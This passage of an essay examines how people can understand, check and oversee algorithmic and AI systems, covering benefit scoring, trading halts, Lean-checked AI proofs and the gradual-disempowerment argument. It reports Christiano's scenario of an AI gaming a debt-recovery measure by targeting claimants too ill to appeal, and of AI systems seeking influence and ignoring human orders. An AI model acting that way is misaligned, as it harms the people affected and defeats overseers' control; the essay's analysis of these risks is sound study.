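An explanation of a complex model may not be accurate. When a model is too complex to describe, engineers often build a simpler one that imitates it and explain that instead. Rudin points out that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original exactly, nobody would need the original. If the two agree 90 percent of the time, the imitation is wrong about one case in ten, and the person reading the explanation cannot tell which.

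An imitation can even make the same predictions for different reasons. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, since age and criminal history correlate with race in the data and could produce the same pattern. COMPAS could still be unfair, because a model can treat a group badly without using race as an input. But a defendant who relied on the formula might challenge the use of race when the real problem was an error in his criminal record. Similarly, the resident could understand her whole letter and still appeal on the wrong ground.

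### Whom an explanation helps

A letter could instead tell the resident what would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. For example, the office might write that it would not have flagged her claim if she had reported her income on time for the past six months. The office can produce this explanation by changing her details and running the model again, without revealing the model.

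In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk compares counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have reversed a decision, with publishing as much as possible about the model. She asks whom each approach empowers. A counterfactual helps a person get what she wants but also gives the state more control over how she lives. Usually many changes would have reversed the decision, and the office or its software selects which to mention. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as quitting alcohol or moving to a new home. They would have little choice but to obey, and no way to find out whether the advice made sense.

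A counterfactual can expose a factual error about a person, so Pamuk seems too pessimistic in thinking that people who receive one can only decide whether to act on it. If the office wrote to the resident that her claim would have passed had her brother lived elsewhere, she would immediately spot its mistake. But a counterfactual reveals very little about whether the model treats people fairly.

Even with full transparency, mainly experts can check a model for unfairness. Most residents could do nothing with a list of its parameters. Officials often do not understand the systems either, so they hire specialists, sometimes from the company that built the model. These specialists decide what to tell officials and the public, and may have their own reasons to leave things out. Publishing the model therefore makes it harder for the government to hide mistakes, but it also makes the public more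 dependent on unelected specialists.

Pamuk proposes that governments justify the system as a whole. They would have to tell the public what the model is for, what result it is designed to maximise and which groups gain or lose from it, and defend those choices by standards that voters can dispute. This is close to what the resident needs as a voter, since she can judge, without knowing how a decision tree works, whether catching one fraudster is worth investigating five honest families. She would still depend on experts for the figure of five, though an independent auditor would reduce that dependence.

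### Systems that pause

None of these explanations would help during a crash that lasts half a second. After May 2010, American regulators and exchanges introduced rules that stop trading when prices move too far. In the current version, known as Limit Up-Limit Down, the exchanges calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5 percent above or below that average. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

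A share that has averaged $40 can therefore trade no lower than $38 before a pause becomes possible. This rule would have prevented Accenture's shares from falling to one cent within minutes in 2010. A separate rule stops trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes at 13 percent, and for the rest of the day at 20 percent. The 15-minute pauses do not apply late in the afternoon.

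Five minutes is long enough to cancel a faulty order or switch off a program, but too short to understand a crash like the one in 2010, which took regulators months. A pause therefore lets people stop the damage without first understanding its cause, which they can investigate afterwards.

Pauses do not keep prices up when there is good reason for them to fall. The 7 percent rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on March 16 the index still closed 12 percent down. Pauses also stop people who urgently need cash from selling, and a halt in one place can make prices elsewhere less reliable. On August 24, 2015, American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it owns because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. With so many halts, they could not do this safely,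 and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

A badly designed trading pause may speed up a fall, because investors who expect one have a reason to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed the market on its first day and again three days later, less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. The two limits were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly when trading resumed. Investors already had other reasons to sell that week, so the rule was probably not the only cause of the falls.

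If the benefits office waited two weeks before acting on a score, a claimant would have time to correct her file, but the ten reviewers would still have time for only about 3 percent of the files. For them to read every file, the office would have to limit the model to the 320 scores a day that they can check. The model would then score each of the 50,000 claimants about once every seven months instead of once a week, so some errors and some fraud would continue for months longer.

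### Answers that people can check without understanding them

People can sometimes verify a system's output, or check whether it is right, even when they cannot understand how the system produced it. This is possible because finding an answer can be much harder than checking it. For example, finding the two factors of 39,888,977 is much harder than multiplying them together to confirm that they are correct.

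The best example is in mathematics, where a computer program called Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean eases a "trust bottleneck" in the field, where no researcher can personally check every result. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by its AI. About 45 percent came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

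A reader can trust a proof that has passed this check without following any of it. But she still needs to know what the AI proved, which can be surprisingly hard. Xena gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A one-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A worse mistake would be to state something true but easier to prove than intended. If the line covered only n = 4, for instance, Lean would correctly accept a proof, but only of a case that Fermat himself had proved.

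Xena reports that among 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so the computer has not checked the proof of the conjecture. Someone who saw only that the code had passed could easily misjudge what the computer had checked.

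Reading a theorem's statement can be a large task. An AI system built by the company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups in the classification, and thought the best evidence that these definitions were right was that the proof worked.

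People also have to confirm that the computer actually checked the proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists tests for this, such as whether the code runs without errors, whether the program checks the file containing the main theorem, and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. These tests require some skill, though far less than following the proof, and sometimes a powerful computer. When Xena's author tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at home, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him access to one with 96 processor cores.

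In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), a mathematician believes results that the proof assistant Lean has checked but calls this an appeal to authority. He does not think he knows a theorem until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. This understanding may not matter to someone who only wants to use the theorem. It matters more to someone who wants to extend the proof or find out why it works, just as an official who has to repair a scoring model needs more than an assurance that its answers are right.

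### How much of a public decision can be checked this way

Some parts of a benefits decision are as easy to specify as a theorem. If the law sets out exactly how benefits fall as income rises, a computer can confirm that the office has deducted the right amount. It can also check that two identical claims get the same score, or that changing only a person's nationality never changes her score.

Passing these checks guarantees less than it seems to. A model that ignores nationality can still flag one nationality more often, because other facts, such as an address, may be closely related to it. The city could require the rates of wrongful flags to differ by less than two percentage points between groups, but which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow are political choices. Officials would also have to investigate a random sample of claims to find out which flags were wrong, because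 no computer can prove from the file whether the resident's brother still lives with her.

A specification can also be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have passed a check of its arithmetic. A computer applying the rule that income must be spread evenly over the year would have confirmed that the woman in the earlier example owed $5,850. But the rule was wrong, and finding the mistake took people who knew the law and how claimants earned their money.

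Predictions are even harder to check. A score of 0.8 cannot be right or wrong about one claim in the way that a sum can. An auditor can investigate 1,000 claims with that score and count how many contain errors, but a good average does not explain to an honest claimant why the decision about her was made. In United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that governments must oversee how a system reaches its decisions as well as whether they are accurate, because even a decision backed by the best possible statistics can be unjust when nobody can give reasons for it, challenge it or take responsibility for it. Checkable outputs are therefore most useful for the parts of a decision where everyone already agrees what a right answer is. People still have to argue about the other parts, and they need reasons they can understand to do so.

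### Systems that nobody examines

All of these requirements make a system easier to examine, but somebody still has to examine it. Xena noted in November 2026 that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on OpenAI's October papers, although the code was public and nothing prevented it. Those papers had an audience of trained mathematicians, many of whom enjoy this kind of work.

People are less eager to examine a scoring model. As a voter, the resident had reason to spend less than two and a half minutes on it, and even a model with five inputs and a one-page guide would probably take her longer than that to judge. Making the model simple therefore doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. If the city wants someone to watch it between elections, it has to pay an auditor, give the auditor the data and publish the findings.

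## Which explanation fits the fear of human disempowerment

An unmonitored scoring model can harm the people of one city, but they can still vote out the mayor or move away. Some researchers fear a much larger harm they call gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. Ignorance might be the cause, either because people choose not to learn about these systems or because they are unable to understand them. But people can also understand a system well and still lack the power to change it.

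### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term. Its argument does not require AI to rebel or improve suddenly.

It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures give people much of what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these institutions can run without human work and thought.

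A government that needs skilled workers and loyal soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. Culture depends on people too, since an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear along with them.

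AI could remove this dependence. If it can do most jobs better and more cheaply, wages shrink, and people lose power as customers as well as workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to please everyone else. AI soldiers do not refuse orders. An ideology that spreads among AI systems can survive even if it ruins the people who believe it. All of this can happen without anyone wanting it, because companies adopt AI to keep up with their competitors, and countries to keep up with their rivals.

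The losses then reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more. Attempts to repair one institution can weaken another. For example, if the government supports displaced workers with money from AI companies, they keep an income, but the government no longer depends on them, and they rely on it for that income.

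Kulveit and colleagues think that humans' loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and might end in extinction. In the milder outcome they describe, people are rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worst, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford to live.

This argument about incentives has little direct evidence behind it. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of American GDP had been stable for over a century, so the most obvious measure did not yet show the change they fear. They also point out that nobody has seen a society that did not depend on human work, so it is hard to judge how much that dependence matters.

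The paper's closest comparison is with rentier states, which depend on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens more than states that depend on taxes. The comparison supports the paper's argument only up to a point. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though its citizens still pay high taxes. Good institutions may therefore last long after a government finds another source of money.

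### If everyone understood tomorrow

The share of this danger that comes from ignorance is the share that would disappear if everyone fully understood every AI-driven system they depend on. For that share, a stakes test could help show whether people had been unwilling or unable to learn. If some danger would remain, people lack something other than understanding.

| What Kulveit and colleagues expect | Main cause | Would the danger pass if everyone understood? |
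|---|---|---|
| People and companies stop investing in skills that AI may replace | Rational ignorance | Only until the skills faded again |
| AI works too fast and on too large a scale to oversee | Inability to understand | Partly, because people could set better limits in advance |
| Laws suit machines better than people | Inability to understand | Mostly, if courts still had to listen |
| Workers lose bargaining power | Lack of leverage | No |
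| Governments stop needing citizens' taxes and service | Lack of leverage | No |
| Companies and countries that keep people in charge fall behind | Lack of leverage over rivals | Only if the rivals could also agree to hold back |

Kulveit and colleagues call the falling investment in skills "anticipatory disinvestment", because it begins before AI can do the work. Suppose that training to assess benefit claims costs a student $40,000 and would raise her pay by $8,000 a year. The training is worth $80,000 if she expects to do the job for ten years, but only $24,000 if she expects AI to replace her after three, in which case she does something else. She could have learned the job but chose not to. If enough students make the same choice, the office runs out of assessors and has to automate, even if AI would otherwise have taken much longer to become good enough to replace them.

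If everyone gained an assessor's skills tomorrow, the office would have plenty of people who could check its model. But they would still have little reason to practise, so the shortage would eventually return.

Inability plays a larger part in the claims about oversight and law. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work on a scale "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". Full understanding would overcome the problem of complexity, but not those of speed and volume. A trader who understood every program in the market still could not react within half a second, though she could choose better rules before trading began.

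Kulveit and colleagues also imagine AI systems drafting and interpreting laws until nobody can understand the laws without AI help. Understanding would help people much more here, because a claimant who knew what the rules meant could argue her own case, as long as somebody with the authority to change the decision had to hear it.

### People who understand but lack leverage

Leverage is the power a person has over an institution because it needs her work, money or consent. Suppose the staff of the benefits office want it to stop investigating people solely because of a score, and that this change would cost the office $50,000 a week. If staff decide every claim, a strike costs the office $200,000 a week, so giving in is cheaper. If AI decides 90 percent of the claims, the same strike costs only $20,000 a week, and the office can wait for it to end. The staff may understand the model equally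 well in both cases.

The Robodebt scheme lasted partly because claimants did not know about the income averaging. But the government lawyers and the tribunal member who had recognised the legal problem could not stop it by themselves.

Competition leaves even powerful people without leverage over their rivals. The head of a company may understand exactly where automation is leading and still automate, because customers will move to a cheaper competitor if she does not. Kulveit and colleagues think countries face the same pressure.

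The disempowerment argument's central claim is that institutions will stop needing people, who will then lose their leverage. Rational ignorance and inability to understand AI-driven systems make this loss harder to notice and resist, but overcoming both would not restore workers' bargaining power.

Lack of leverage can also cause ignorance. If the city stops acting on its residents' votes, no vote can settle the outcome, so under the learning rule residents gain nothing by studying before they vote. An observer who later finds that residents know nothing about the city's systems might think their ignorance caused their loss of power, when the loss of power came first.

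Even though ignorance is not the main cause of disempowerment, curing it early could help a great deal. Workers can still strike today, and governments still need their taxes. If everyone understood tomorrow what was happening, people could use that power to protect their position in law before they lost it. If they understood only in thirty years, they might see their decline in detail but be unable to stop it.

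Neither paying people to learn nor simplifying the systems would directly restore people's leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing income from AI to subsidise human participation in important sectors, restricting what AI systems can own, and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. They also want AI systems or their outputs to be easy for people to understand, which would help people follow laws written for machines but would not protect their wages.

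### When people can no longer tell what has gone wrong

An earlier account gives inability a much larger role. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can measure how many crimes people report more easily than how many it prevents. As AI gets better at improving the measured number, the gap between that number and what people want may grow.

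Suppose the benefits office judges an AI system by how much overpaid money it recovers. Training might lead the system to pursue claimants who pay without arguing, whether or not they owe anything. If officials notice, they can count only debts that nobody successfully appeals. The system might then target claimants who are too ill or too busy to appeal. Officials can correct the measure again, but each correction requires them to understand how the last one failed.

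Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to correct by reasoning about it, so they have to rely on trial and error, which again needs something easy to measure. Meanwhile, people may be getting richer, and experts may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. He doubts there will be a clear moment when everyone recognises the failure.

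If everyone understood these systems, much of this would be prevented, because people could see which measures had stopped tracking what they cared about. But in Christiano's account, people also lose the power to change course. He expects countries that try to slow down to fall behind economically and militarily, and large attempts at reform to meet resistance from the many AI systems pursuing simple goals. In the second half of his essay, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. A general might then understand immediately that the army's machines were ignoring her order and still be unable to make them obey.

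He describes what failure would probably look like if researchers do not learn how to build AI that tries to do what people want. His account also assumes that people's reasoning will stay about as weak as it is now. If AI tools could reliably show officials how a measure was going wrong, officials might be able to keep correcting it for much longer.

### How much citizens need to understand

The philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher thinks opaque government is a problem even when its decisions are good. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part in decisions. He argues that a government may rightfully coerce people only if they can understand and take part in its decision-making. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens the government's legitimacy.

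Danaher illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts goods wherever there is free shelf space. Workers know that this saves space, but they cannot find a particular book without the algorithm's directions. Danaher thinks such a rough understanding is not enough for public decisions. Taxpayers do not need to know every detail of a system that selects people for audits, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses.

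Refusing to use such systems would have a cost, because they can catch more tax evasion and might treat people more fairly than biased officials do. Danaher therefore looks for ways to keep both the systems and the public's role, and doubts each of them:

- Human review fails if nobody can understand the system. If only experts can, the public has exchanged rule by algorithm for rule by experts.
- Drugs or implants that improved people's thinking might help more of them to reach an expert's level, but would not help with a system beyond any expert.
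- Citizens could record what officials do, but a recording does not explain an algorithm.
- Personal AI assistants could explain other systems, but most people would depend on whoever built the assistant.

He ends with a cautious combination of laws that allow only systems experts can review and better technology that helps everyone else reach the experts' level.

Personal AI assistants have become much more practical since 2016. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain a letter from the benefits office. Danaher worried that people would defer to such assistants, and the experiments in which people followed an AI's wrong answers about films suggest that his worry was reasonable.

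*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a different standard. It argues that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component of a system, as long as working institutions let them shape its aims, challenge its decisions and revise the arrangements that govern it. By this standard, handing decisions to AI is not disempowerment in itself. It becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence.

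Amsterdam's welfare model supports their view, because the city was able to shelve it without knowing why its correction had failed.

However, institutions cannot work unless somebody in them understands enough. A court needs judges who can tell a good explanation from a bad one, and a city can abandon its model only if it still has people who know how to assess claims without it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that formal authority could remain after effective influence is gone. A city council would be in that position if it always had to approve the model's next version because nobody remembered another way to run the office.

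Danaher and the Sienickis agree that nobody has to understand everything, but Danaher is unhappy with leaving the understanding to experts, while the Sienickis' standard allows it if the experts' institutions answer to the public. Their standard seems more realistic, since few people can follow a modern tax code either. Danaher responds to that comparison by arguing that people's present dependence on experts is a compromise they should escape if they can. He also warns that AI may widen the gap between experts and everyone else, in which case the public would find it harder to tell whether those institutions still worked.

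### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for leaving out what people do when they feel threatened. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse, such as companies using their profits to gain political influence, but neglect feedback that would slow it down, such as people forming movements, going on strike and sometimes rioting. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results across countries, because their laws and institutions differ, rather than producing one worldwide decline.

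Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, perhaps before such AI exists. For example, if workers believe their jobs are about to disappear, that belief could start a political conflict whether or not it is true.

His examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. The Luddites lost, but not because they failed to understand what power looms would do to their work. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed writers. Both examples fit an explanation based on leverage better than one based on ignorance.

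The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that economic power would spread into politics and culture, and that governments could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. But they say little about strikes, social movements or open conflict, and Jedlička is right that these could change the outcome long before people had lost all their leverage.

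### What the public already knows

Americans have noticed AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC, in which 64 percent said that AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Democrats (76 percent) were more likely than Republicans (54 percent) to say it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

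Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans would rather slow AI development than stop it.

These results make radical ignorance an unlikely explanation for the broad danger, because most people know there is something to worry about. They may still be radically ignorant of particular systems, such as a scoring model in their own city.

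The polls are much weaker evidence of what people understand. Someone might answer that AI is developing too fast after studying it for years or after reading one headline. Fear of extinction is also different from fear of a slow loss of influence. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. A person with that worry may never have considered what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

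According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. This difference would be surprising if people's concern depended only on how much they had learned about AI. Politics probably affects the answers, although the two groups may also have learned different things.

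Christiano predicted that many people would have a vague sense that something was wrong and that their demands for reform would be poorly directed. The polls fit his prediction, but they would look much the same if the public understood AI well. A survey could help separate rational ignorance from inability to understand by asking people how their own local office chooses which claims to investigate, giving them a day to find out, and paying some generously for a correct answer. If the paid group did much better, low motivation would explain part of the others' ignorance.

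The AP-NORC results are also weak evidence that some voters lack influence over AI policy. Asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent of adults said neither could do a good job. A voter who knows she wants human control but trusts no party to provide it may not gain much influence by learning more, and may have less reason to study the parties' proposals.

### From not learning to not being able to learn

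Rational ignorance can turn into inability over time. Suppose the resident would need ten hours a year, worth $200, to keep up with changes to the scoring model. Each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that the office will demand $15,000 from her, and knowing the model would raise her chance of winning an appeal by 20 percentage points. The knowledge would be worth $3,000 to her if she faced that demand, but only $60 a year on average, so she does not keep up.

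After ten years the demand arrives. Catching up would take 100 hours of her time, worth $2,000, and she would gladly do it to gain $3,000. But she has two weeks to appeal and can spare only 30 hours. She made a sensible choice every year, and now she is unable to learn enough in time. She could pay an expert to help her, unless the people who might have become experts also chose not to learn.

The same could happen to a whole institution, either because people lose skills, which Kulveit and colleagues stress, or because the system becomes too complex for them, which Danaher stresses. Danaher expects governments to begin with algorithms that are fairly easy to follow and later depend on ones beyond human reason. He adds that it may be very hard to insist on understandable systems once opaque ones dominate.

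*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives the most explicit account of how one stage leads to the next. It describes governments that already use very capable AI. News and information systems draw attention to dramatic crises, so governments spend their money and staff on those and neglect slower dangers. Experts in long-term problems leave or move to emergency work. Human deliberation then looks slow and expensive compared with AI, so officials delegate more decisions to it. With less practice, they lose the ability to judge what the AI recommends and eventually can no longer challenge it.

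In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall too low to recover. Standard safeguards, such as procedures for challenging decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. Sahoo therefore proposes protected budgets for long-term work and a rule that people must deliberate on some important decisions even when AI would be faster, because the ability to deliberate fades without use.

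The simulations show what follows from Sahoo's assumptions, but they don't test those assumptions against the history of any real institution. The claim that recovery becomes impossible depends on governments never paying to rebuild expertise, because that spending would compete with emergencies and with cheaper AI. That may often be true, but after a disaster voters sometimes force governments to spend money they would not have spent before.

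Some evidence supports the first stage. Companies seem to be hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, which may leave fewer capable checkers later, and people at the software company that doubled its output reviewed a smaller share of its code. Evidence for the second stage is much weaker. Kulveit and colleagues give no data on declining skills, and neither hiring figures nor review rates show that people have become unable to do the work. In the coding experiment, programmers caught more hidden defects after a little feedback and practice, so some lost skills might return quickly. But those tasks were short, and rebuilding a profession would take much longer.

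A benefits office could look for the change by repeating a stakes test every year. Suppose that in the first year, reviewers catch 40 percent of bad scores for ordinary pay and 80 percent for a large bonus. If the bonus raises the figure only from 20 to 25 percent ten years later, a problem that was mostly one of choice has become mostly one of inability. The office could also test reviewers on files kept from the first year. If they do badly on those too, they have lost skill, but if they do badly only on new files, the system has probably become too complex for them.
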